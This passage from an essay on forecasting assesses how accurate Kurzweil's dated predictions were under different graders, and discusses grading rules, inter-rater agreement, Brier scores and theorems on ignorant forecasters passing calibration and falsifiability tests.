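Several rival views also predict fast progress. Walsh expected superhuman machines without an explosion. Someone who thinks progress comes mainly from spending would also have predicted rapid gains in 2026, since spending has grown rapidly. These views differ from Good's about what would happen if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing. Progress would slow down on the spending view, but it would keep speeding up if the feedback were strong enough for an explosion.

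No company is likely to freeze its budget to test this, but a shortage of chips or money could provide the test. A defender could also commit to a prediction, for example that once AI does 90% of the research at a leading laboratory, each of the next three doublings of algorithmic efficiency will take less time than the one before, after adjusting for growth in chips and staff. If the laboratory published its data, outsiders could check the prediction without waiting until 2045.

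Good's original argument has no such conditions, so its defenders can always say that the machines are not yet intelligent enough for the explosion to begin. This is a fair reply today, when people still direct most of the research. If machines took over the research and progress then slowed, the same reply would be an immunising move, unless the defenders had said beforehand how capable the machines had to be.

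## How many of Kurzweil's predictions came true?

Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions for people to count his hits and misses. Good's argument has not yet been tested in this way. Most of the counts use Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. By his own count, 86% of the predictions for 2009 were right or nearly right. Other people's counts range from 7% to about half, though the 7% count uses a different list of predictions.

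### Kurzweil's own count

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, went one by one through the 147 predictions that he found in the book for 2009. He sorted them into four groups:

- 115 were entirely correct by the end of 2009 (78%).
- 12 were "essentially correct" (8%).
- 17 were partially correct (12%).
- 3 were wrong (2%).

The first two groups together make 127 predictions, or 86%.

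Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions that would probably come true within the next year or two. He argued that his predictions were for decades rather than single years. He added that his critics had accused him of being wrong by decades or centuries, or of predicting things that would never happen, but never of being a few years out. One prediction he rated essentially correct was that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counted the phone, camera, music player and headset in someone's pockets and the computer and printer on the desk, and got "close to a dozen".

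The "partially correct" group includes some predictions whose main claim was false. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. In 2010 he acknowledged that this had not happened, but he gave himself partial credit because good dictation apps for phones had appeared in December 2009.

He had published a higher score that January. The blogger Michael Anissimov had suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 looked wrong, and Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 of them. He called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, which makes 102 successes, or 94.4%. Of the other six, he called three partially correct, two about ten years off, and one, which he said was a joke anyway, "just wrong". The October list has 39 more predictions from the same book. It has the same number of outright failures, but 14 more predictions that were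 only partially correct.

Other futurists have also given themselves high marks. One of them, in *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, called Kurzweil's grades "essentially sound" and reported that 66% of his own forecasts from the 1990s were correct and another 22% essentially correct.

### Rennie's review and Kurzweil's reply

Rennie reviewed the predictions in IEEE Spectrum in 2010 without scoring them. He accepted that Kurzweil had "got a lot right", but found that the correct statements were often joined to others that were slightly or badly wrong. For example, Kurzweil correctly expected schools to use more technology, but he also wrote that students would speak to computers weighing less than a pound or write on them with a stylus, while software did the teaching and teachers looked after the students' motivation and well-being.

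Rennie accused Kurzweil of having it both ways on cancer. In the main text of the book, Kurzweil suggested only that drugs that block blood vessel growth in tumours would help reduce cancer. But the book also contains a playful dialogue in which an interviewer from the future tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he wasn't willing to predict that.

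Rennie also thought that people gave Kurzweil too much credit for predicting, in 1990, that the public would use computer networks for information and services. The French were already doing so. Their government had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, and by 1987 there were almost three million terminals. This is a fair reason not to call the prediction original, but it was still accurate.

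Kurzweil had told Anissimov that he favoured holding futurists to account, as long as reviewers avoided selection bias and "myopic interpretations". When he objected to Rennie's article, he emphasised the word "foolproof", which Rennie had not written. The magazine's editors admitted inserting it by mistake.

The complaint about selection bias is partly justified against other reviewers. According to Kurzweil's reply, which the Foresight Institute reproduced, Newsweek printed a short scorecard that listed three accurate predictions and a larger number of false ones. Nobody can estimate the success rate of more than a hundred predictions from a handful picked by an editor. *Disappointment in the Future* (2009) used a longer list compiled by a forum user and judged that it was "not looking good", but gave no count.

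In 2012 Alex Knapp wrote in Forbes that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were "mostly inaccurate". According to *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), Kurzweil called this headline "blatantly inaccurate" and pointed to his own report. One of the disputed passages, reprinted in The New Atlantis, said that cheaper computing was lowering prices in almost every part of the economy, and was judged "Wrong in every way."

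### Volunteers grade the predictions

The researcher Stuart Armstrong avoided selection bias by choosing predictions at random. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter on 2009, drew ten, and allowed until the end of 2011 for them to come true. Five were true to some extent, four were false to some extent, and he could not classify the tenth.

Ten is a small sample, but it is large enough to test the figure of 86%. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the results, every success rate between 0% and 100% seems equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* predictions, the average estimate of the rate is

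(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Excluding the prediction that Armstrong could not classify, Kurzweil's accuracy was 6/11, or about 55%. On the same assumption, the probability that his true accuracy was 86% or more is below 1%. When Armstrong changed two verdicts in Kurzweil's favour, this probability rose to only about 6%.

He next split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them, publishing the results in 2013 in *Assessing Kurzweil*. Nine people graded as many statements as they liked as "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". They rated 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, counting every grade equally. Giving each person equal weight instead, so that those who graded most did not dominate, made very little difference.

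A separate group also graded the predictions through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points. Only 30% of their grades were on the true side and 57% were on the false side. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%, but still called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30% was much better than chance, because there are many more ways for such a prediction to be false than true. When readers asked him for the chance rate, he said his comparison was only a subjective impression and there was no decent way to work out a rate.

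In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019 (*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, 2020). 34 volunteers graded 105 statements, giving 3,078 grades in all. They marked 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecidable, 15% weakly false and just over half false. All 34 agreed on only five statements, which they graded false.

These percentages are shares of the grades, not of the predictions. The programmer Dan Luu objects that we can't work out from them how many predictions came true, because some volunteers skipped statements. Skipping can't have distorted the 2019 figures much, since 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement and supplied about four-fifths of the grades. Luu also averaged the grades for each statement. When those averages are rounded to the nearest point on the scale, 3 of the 105 statements come out as "true" and 32 as "false". An average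 gets that close to the end of the scale only when nearly everyone agrees, so 3 is too low as a count of the successes. But an average of "false" requires just as much agreement, and about ten times as many statements got one.

### Luu's 7%

In 2022, Luu made his own count by grading Kurzweil's predictions for years up to 2019, as listed on Wikipedia. He used the version of the list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited in an article to support the 86% figure.

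He judged each prediction as written. He counted near misses as false, and did the same for a statement that made several claims if any of them was false. He left out statements that were too vague to judge and a few that he could not easily check. Of the remaining 59, four were true, or 7%. Adding three borderline cases and counting them as true raised the total to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

Most people score low under a rule this strict. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. But the programmer Steve Yegge got about 50% for nine predictions he made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years in his own industry. So it is possible to satisfy the rule, at least for an expert who doesn't look far ahead.

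| Grading | Predictions | Graded by | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Himself | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Himself | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's first sample | 10 for 2009 | Himself | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 9 people | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia, 2013 | For 2009 | Volunteers | 30% | 57% |
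| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 34 people | 24% | About two-thirds |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 for years up to 2019 | Himself | 7% | 93% |

The rows don't add up to 100% where graders also used a category for partly correct or undecidable predictions.

Nobody seems to have published a new count of this size since Luu. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* adds "Sort Of" to its headline, but that doesn't tell readers how many predictions came true. Kurzweil's old figure is still in use. On 3 March 2026, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti opened a profile of him with his claim that 86% of his forecasts come true, and did not mention that anyone else had checked.

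### Which kinds of prediction came true

A single percentage hides large differences between subjects. The table gives two predictions of each kind.

| Kind | Prediction | For | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Translation programs are much better and people routinely use them in conversation | 2019 | True |
| Software | People create most text by dictation | 2009 | False |
| Hardware | People mainly use portable computers | 2009 | True |
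| Hardware | Most computer circuits consist of carbon nanotubes | 2019 | False |
| Virtual reality | Glasses and contact lenses project a virtual world onto the retina | 2019 | False |
| Virtual reality | Simulated touch is completely convincing, and people prefer virtual sex to the real thing | 2019 | False |
| Medicine | Deaf people widely use cochlear implants | 2019 | True |
| Medicine | Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | 2011 | False |

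Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality were his least accurate. Armstrong remarked on how badly they had done when he listed the five statements that every volunteer had marked false.

Kurzweil based his forecast of life expectancy on the wrong figures. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. The trend since 1950 was close to a straight line or slowing down, so there was no reason to expect a sharp acceleration.

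A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 observed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but was generally much better on software. The reader added that useful speech recognition and live translation had arrived only in the previous few years, and that nobody would have predicted them in 1999 by extrapolating from the methods of the time. Kurzweil also expected "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" to be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this false because genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating natural selection, had not caught on. But the part about neural networks was right, and it was an unusual prediction in 1999.

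One likely reason for the difference is that people can download a new program as soon as it works, while a new device needs factories and buyers, and a new treatment has to pass clinical trials. Kurzweil did better when he kept to the subject of his theory, how quickly computing gets cheaper. He predicted that in 2009 a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second. Luu accepts this as technically true, though he thinks it is a poor measure of a computer. It was much harder to predict what people would build with cheaper computing and whether anyone would want to wear the devices.

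The successes were also less bold than the failures. Luu notes that the use of cochlear implants was already growing slowly and steadily when Kurzweil made his prediction, and it kept growing that way. Kurzweil also correctly predicted that the world economy would keep growing. Anyone could have predicted these things without a law of accelerating returns, so they are weak evidence for it. Kurzweil had some bolder successes elsewhere. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

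### Do late successes count?

Some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 describe the present better than they described 2019. He predicted that computers would be making their own work in every field of the arts, including music. Luu thought this was at best technically true in 2019, but programs that compose a song or paint a picture on request are now common. Kurzweil also expected people to be starting deep relationships with automated personalities, and many have since done so with chatbots.

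Other predictions are still false. Computers do not do most of the driving, no country forbids people to drive on motorways without a computer's help, and chip makers still use silicon. Two more predictions came true for an unexpected reason in 2020, when the pandemic moved most teaching and most meetings online. Armstrong had told his volunteers to judge the predictions as of 2019 because the situation in 2020 might not last, and most teaching has since gone back to the classroom.

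A dated forecast that comes true late should not count as a success. As Armstrong noted, most of these predictions will stay true once they have come true, so the score is likely to rise over time even if the forecaster had no idea when they would happen. Someone who predicted every possible invention for next year would eventually have an excellent record. Kurzweil has a particular reason to accept this, because he says he began studying technological trends after seeing that most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted to know when to start his own projects. As Rennie remarked, a business that relied on Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or telephone translation could have been in trouble.

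Predictions that come true late can still show what kind of mistake Kurzweil makes. He may be right about what will happen but set his dates a decade too early, in which case most of the predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. Or everything may take twice as long as he expects, in which case they should be true by 2039. Armstrong suggested grading the list again in both years. The difference matters for the Singularity, which Kurzweil predicted in 2005 for 2045. If he is always a decade early, it will come in 2055, but if everything takes twice as long, it will come in 2085. The first explanation looks unlikely, because the hardware and virtual reality predictions are still far from coming true with three years left until 2029. Some of them may never come true.

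### What a poor record shows

These misses don't support the complaint that Kurzweil's predictions are unfalsifiable. Only about a tenth of the grades in Armstrong's surveys were "cannot decide", a rough measure of how much of the book was too vague to test. People could judge the rest, at least if they were willing to settle on a meaning.

The misses instead count against Kurzweil's reliability, which is one of the criteria in Hansson's definition. Someone who used the book to plan for 2019 would have been wrong about roughly two statements in three. The predictions were also less accurate over the longer period, with 42% true or weakly true after ten years and 24% after twenty. Different volunteers graded the two sets, so stricter grading may explain part of the drop, but forecasts very likely do get less accurate over longer periods. Kurzweil predicted thirty years ahead that machines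 would match people by 2029, and made the prediction for 2045 forty years ahead.

Kurzweil's record gives more reason to doubt his prediction for 2045 than his prediction for 2029. The 2029 prediction is mostly about software, where he has done best. The 2045 prediction also requires people to merge with their machines, and he expects that in the early 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to computers. That requires new hardware and new medicine, the two fields in which he has most often expected too much too soon.

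## How much does a forecaster's score depend on the judge?

Much of the spread in Kurzweil's scores comes from the graders. Armstrong judged five of the ten predictions in his first sample to be true to some extent, but a reader who graded the same ten put the figure at 10–20%. The reader required every part of a prediction to be basically right, while Armstrong required only most of it to be. This surprised Armstrong, who thought he had been too harsh. Both rules are reasonable, and nobody had chosen one before the grading.

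### The choices that move a score

Graders first have to decide what a forecast's words mean. If 30% of students use tablets, the forecast "Students use tablets" is true when it means some students and false when it means most or all. "Routine", "typical" and "widespread" are ambiguous in the same way. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed old long-range forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2019, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions.

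Graders also have to decide how to divide a sentence. Suppose someone predicted in 1999 that by 2019 most adults in rich countries would carry a pocket computer, find their way around with it, and write most of their messages by speaking to it. The first two claims came true and the third did not. The prediction could score:

- 0%, if the whole sentence has to be true.
- 67%, if each claim counts separately.
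- 100%, if the grader calls it "essentially correct" because the main idea was right.

The strict rule suits a business that needs all three things to happen. Counting the claims separately shows how much of the detail was right. The generous rule suits a reader who only wants the general picture. Luu gave Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for his predictions as written, but would give him 7 or 8 for being right about the direction of change.

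Splitting a prediction can also create successes. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true. The prediction failed as a whole, but half of it counted as a success after the split, only because no intelligent roads existed anywhere. Splitting can hurt the forecaster too. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth is false, one mistake counts as four. Counts of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 range from 63 to 172, depending on how the counter divides them.

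Graders also need a tolerance for dates. Armstrong told his 2020 volunteers to count a forecast of a major pandemic "in 2018" as false or weakly false, but "around 2018" as true or weakly true. Kurzweil allowed himself a year or two. A fairer rule might allow more error for longer forecasts, for example one year for a ten-year forecast and two for a twenty-year one, if everyone agreed to it before the results came in. Numerical forecasts need some leeway too. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and a grader has to decide whether an error of 3–4% is a miss.

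Some statements can't be judged true or false. The table shows what Kurzweil's score for 2019 would be if we kept the volunteers' grades and changed only how we added them up.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Only "true" counts | 12% |
| "True" and "weakly true" count | 24% |
| The same, leaving out undecidable grades | 27% |
| The same, with half a point for undecidable grades | 29% |
| The same, with a full point for undecidable grades | 34% |

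The most generous of these rules gives almost three times the score of the strictest.

Finally, graders have to decide what to do with easy predictions. Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore difficulty, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. They gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. Armstrong defended it, since many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. But a forecaster could reach almost any score by adding enough easy predictions.

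### How far the graders agreed

Armstrong's volunteers graded each statement from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false"). He measured their disagreement with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a grade from the average. It is 0 if everyone gives the same grade, 1.4 if the grades are spread evenly over the five options, and 2 if half the graders say "true" and half say "false".

The standard deviation of the graders' verdicts averaged 0.97 over the 105 statements. Ten graders would produce about that figure if five said "false", three "weakly false", one "cannot decide" and one "weakly true". So on a typical statement, most graders leaned the same way and a few did not. The amount of disagreement varied widely between statements, though.

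| Statement about 2019 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Simulated touch is widely available and fully convincing | 0 |
| Computers are largely invisible and embedded everywhere, including in bodies | 0.84 |
| Electronic devices have fully replaced disks and other devices with moving parts | 1.6 |
| Computation is everywhere, so it is rarely an issue if a student has no computer | 1.7 |

A group would reach 1.7 if about a quarter of its members said "true" and the rest said "false". Armstrong thought the words "everywhere" and "rarely an issue" might explain the disagreement about students, and the word "fully" the disagreement about disks, though he considered the statement about disks simply false. Graders were most often undecided about the statement that people now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions. As a reader pointed out, scientists had known this for more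 than a century, so it was hard to see what Kurzweil was predicting.

A typical statement has about thirty grades, and averaging them cancels out most random disagreement. Another thirty similar volunteers would usually give an average within about a quarter of a point of the first group's. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the graders share, which is a likely reason Armstrong's two groups differed by twelve percentage points on the predictions for 2009.

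Graders can also be wrong about the facts. The reader who regraded Armstrong's ten predictions nearly marked one false because he hadn't heard of the systems it described. Such mistakes tend to hurt the forecaster, since a grader may assume that a product he has never heard of doesn't exist. Only about a quarter of the grades for 2009 came with a comment, so most such mistakes would be hard to find. Another reader worried that some volunteers might read the scale backwards. This probably didn't happen in 2020, because a volunteer who had reversed the scale would have called those virtual reality predictions true, and nobody did.

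Simple percentages of agreement can mislead. If two graders each call 90% of statements false at random, they will agree on 82% of them by luck. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two such graders agreed on 91% of the statements, their kappa would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Armstrong published the anonymised grades, so anyone can calculate these figures for Kurzweil's predictions.

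### Is grading by judgement unscientific?

Other fields also depend on judgement. Teachers mark essays, and radiologists decide whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. Critics of psychiatry emphasised the low figure, which was available because the researchers had measured the disagreement and published it. A field can use such measurements to find out which of its categories need work.

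Subjective grading is therefore compatible with science if other people can repeat it and see how much the result changes, but it limits which conclusions are safe. Nobody can say whether Kurzweil's accuracy for 2009 was 35% or 45%, because two groups of graders differed by more than that. However, no outside grading came close to his own figure of 86%, so that figure depends on him being the judge.

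The best of several known ways to reduce the problem is to set *resolution criteria*, which are rules fixed in advance for what will count as the forecast coming true. "Most students use tablets" could become "a named government survey for 2030 reports that more than half of pupils aged 11 to 16 use a tablet in class at least weekly". This takes skill, and Muehlhauser warns that even a precise forecast can become impossible to judge if the source disappears. Researchers checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000 found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000.

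When the criteria are missing, several graders should work independently. Armstrong's first large study partly did this. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, each volunteer received the 172 statements in a different random order, so that people who stopped early would cover different parts of the list. But only nine of the 18 people who signed up took part, and they all came from two internet forums, one for rationalists and one for futurists. They also knew they were grading Kurzweil. A blind test would mix his statements with those of other writers and remove the names. It might also include invented statements, to measure how readily the graders answer "true".

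### When a panel decides

Forecasters can sometimes name a judge instead of defining their terms. Muehlhauser describes a Metaculus question about whether either of two groups of inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of low-energy nuclear reactions, a successor to cold fusion, by the end of 2018. Two named judges would settle the question, and three named physicists would vote if the judges disagreed. Such a forecast is precise, but it is partly a forecast of what the judges will think.

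The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, has used the same method for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median member of its expert panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median *superforecaster*, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, in 2047. The definition is demanding, since AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

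In the argument over GPT-6 Astra, people had no agreed way to settle whether AGI had arrived, whereas a vote gives a definite answer. The panel can also take account of machines that nobody imagined when the institute wrote the question. But the answer mixes two uncertainties. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that machines will meet the definition by 2050. She thinks most panellists would recognise this with 90% probability, and that they would announce it wrongly with 10% probability if machines had not met it. Her forecast for the vote should be

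0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Here the two errors nearly cancel out. If she thought the panel was so cautious that it would recognise AGI only half the time, and would never announce it too early, her forecast would fall to 35% even though her view of the technology hadn't changed. The panel's verdict could also change when members join or leave. The institute could separate views about the vote from views about the technology by asking panellists to forecast each one, and by publishing the size of the majority as well as the verdict.

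### Comparing a score with something

A percentage of successes means little until we know how hard the predictions were. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan mostly takes the safe side against people with extreme opinions. He was also a little lucky, since he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. His record shows that he judges well which bets to accept, but not that he forecasts better than someone who gets half of a set of daring predictions right. His method will also never predict a great change until it is already likely.

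It is hard to judge afterwards how difficult a prediction was. Kurzweil predicted that China would become a powerful economic player by 2009, and two of Armstrong's readers argued about whether this was obvious. One said that China already had the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999 and was growing fast. The other replied that people had once said similar things about Japan, whose growth then stopped. We would know how obvious the prediction seemed if someone had asked a hundred educated people in 1999. One reader did remember marking the predictions he agreed with in the margins of Kurzweil's book when he was a schoolboy.

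Probabilities allow a fairer comparison. Weather forecasters have long used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose three out of ten predicted technologies arrive on time, which is the usual rate for such technologies. A *base-rate forecaster* knows only this rate and gives each technology a 30% chance. An informed forecaster gives 80% to four of them, including the three that arrive, and 10% to the other six. An enthusiast gives all ten 90%.

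| Forecaster | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | (3 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.01)/10 | 0.082 |
| Base rate | (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09)/10 | 0.21 |
| Enthusiast | (3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81)/10 | 0.57 |

The informed forecaster's error is about 61% lower than the base-rate forecaster's. The enthusiast would have done better by saying 50% every time.

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly *calibrated*, because exactly 30% of the events to which he gave 30% happened, but he can't tell a technology that will arrive from one that won't. The Brier score measures both skills. It equals the base-rate forecaster's score, plus a penalty for bad calibration, minus a reward for separating the events that happen from those that don't. For the informed forecaster, that is 0.21 + 0.007 − 0.135 = 0.082.

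The Brier score also gives people a reason to be honest. If someone believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggeration makes the expected score worse.

Predictions without probabilities cannot be scored in this way. Kurzweil usually wrote that something would happen, or described it as already happening in the year concerned. If we read each statement as 100%, the Brier score is the share of failures, and someone who privately meant 60% gets the same penalty as someone who was certain. If we guess the probability he meant, we are scoring our own guess. Words such as "likely" don't help, because people attach very different numbers to them. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner give a possible example in *Superforecasting* (2015). The military told President Kennedy that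 the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance", and the man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

### How far ahead can people forecast?

The best evidence on expert forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts for probabilities about elections, economies and wars. Each question had a fixed set of possible answers, so he knew how often a random guesser, or "dart-throwing chimp", would be right, which was half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three. On average, the experts did only a little better than that. In his later tournaments, about a year before a question closed, ordinary volunteers were roughly at chance on one measure of accuracy, while the top performers, called superforecasters, were well above it.

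These results are of little use for judging forecasts about 2045. Most questions in the tournaments closed within six months. The "long-term" forecasts in the 2005 book were mostly for three to five years ahead, and Muehlhauser found that accuracy fell less over that time than people often claim. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported that, in forecasts up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes of borders. The difficulty of forecasting that far ahead can therefore depend on the subject.

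Muehlhauser could not find a good study of varied forecasts at least ten years old. The old forecasts were vague and gave no probabilities, and nobody had recorded how well a simple method would have done. He commissioned a new study and then advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. Another Open Philanthropy page describes a panel that graded the technology forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The panel gave one of its highest ratings to the forecast of many uses for lasers and one of its lowest to human hibernation. The panellists disagreed greatly about how many of the forecasts had come true.

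In 2022 Gavin Leech and his colleagues at the research company Arb graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had commissioned the work to see whether people can say anything useful about the distant future. The group collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. They gave each prediction two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong. They also rated each prediction's difficulty, from "already generally known" to "prescient". Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky concluded that the record looked "fine".

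Some of the successes are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and photographs and to read from books. Others are worth little, such as Heinlein's prediction that there would be no time travel. Heinlein also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions was more or less certain to be right.

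Arb published its data and offered readers $5 for every cell they corrected, a useful remedy that few other graders have tried. One reader questioned Arb's decision to mark as correct Heinlein's prediction that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb agreed to change the grade to "ambiguous", though the reader thought the prediction was completely wrong. Arb and the reader could not agree about Heinlein's claim that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door" and would be "yours when you pay for it". Arb read this as a forecast of cheap tickets and marked it wrong, while the reader thought Heinlein meant that money was the only obstacle.

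In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used language models to repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. Across runs on the same text, an older model found 6 to 17 predictions and a newer one found 12 to 17, so language models are also inconsistent about what counts as one prediction. In a typical run, seven of the ten predictions that matched Arb's received the same score. Spicer had adjusted his instructions several times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent graders would be.

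Spicer says that Luu disputes this way of grading, and Luu's general objections do apply to it. Luu says that he gave futurists low scores even though he graded generously, crediting predictions that came true for a different reason from the one the forecaster gave. On a strict reading, he says, those predictions were false. He also objects to giving credit for volume, since someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can show a long list of successes with an accuracy of 4%. And he accuses longtermists, who think we should give great weight to the far future, of rounding evidence up as Kurzweil does.

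The strict reading seems too harsh for judging a forecast, although it is the right one for judging the theory behind it. Luu's complaint about rounding up is more serious, because Karnofsky had no baseline and had to decide by feel whether 50% was good. Luu also found that the people who forecast well knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes. If so, the average score of three novelists is weak evidence of how well a careful specialist can forecast, and it gives specialists little reassurance.

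### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

A forecaster can cheat even when the forecasts are probabilities and the rules are clear. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test, whatever the weather turns out to be.

The forecaster gives a probability of rain each day. In the long run, it should rain on about 30% of the days when he says 30%, about 40% of the days when he says 40%, and so on. A forecaster with a fixed rule can fail this test. If an opponent controls the weather and knows the rule, the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra therefore let the forecaster choose his forecast at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all past results, but not today's random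 choice.

Foster later gave an easy-to-follow version of the proof. The forecaster keeps a record for each probability he uses. Suppose it has rained on five more of the "30%" days than it should have, and on three fewer of the "40%" days. He then says 30% with probability 3/8 and 40% with probability 5/8. If it rains, the 30% record gets worse and the 40% record gets better. If it stays dry, the opposite happens. With these odds, the expected damage and improvement almost cancel in both cases, so the opponent gains almost nothing from either choice. Because it can't rain too seldom on "0%" days or too often on "100%" days, two neighbouring records of this kind always exist unless some record is already exactly right. Over a long enough time, the errors shrink to about the distance between neighbouring forecasts, which the forecaster can make as small as he likes.

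A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be no help to someone making plans. Calibration alone therefore cannot prove knowledge, which is a good reason to use the Brier score and compare it with another forecaster's.

Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni applied a similar idea to Popper's criterion in *Falsifiability* (2011). They imagine a tester who pays an expert in advance for a falsifiable theory, meaning one that always excludes some possible future, whatever has happened so far. If what the theory excludes happens, the expert pays a penalty. The tester hopes that only people who know something will accept these terms.

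An ignorant expert can accept these terms too. Suppose the data are a string of zeros and ones that record dry and rainy days. The expert picks one sequence of 20 results at random and announces that the next 20 days will not follow it. There are 1,048,576 such sequences, so his chance of being wrong is about one in a million, whatever the weather. To keep his theory falsifiable after that, he also excludes a random sequence of 21 results, then one of 22, and so on. The total risk stays below two in a million. His claims are all falsifiable but contain no useful information. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if an informed expert would accept the tester's terms, an ignorant one can choose theories at random in a way that makes the risk small enough to accept, whatever the penalty.

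These results depend on their assumptions. The expert must be able to choose at random, and he must care only about passing. The tester faces one expert and has no view about which theories are plausible. If any of this changes, the tester can do better:

- With two experts, he can compare the probabilities they gave to what happened. Studies by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein and by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, both from 2008, show that an ignorant expert can't reliably beat an informed one in such a comparison.
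- He can accept only theories simple enough to be learned from a limited amount of data, which excludes many of the random ones.
- He can use a test that is so hard to cheat that no computer could do the necessary calculations in time.
- He can choose other terms. Olszewski and Sandroni found that some contracts that punish an expert when the evidence goes against a theory do separate the informed from the ignorant, while contracts that reward an expert when the evidence supports it do not.

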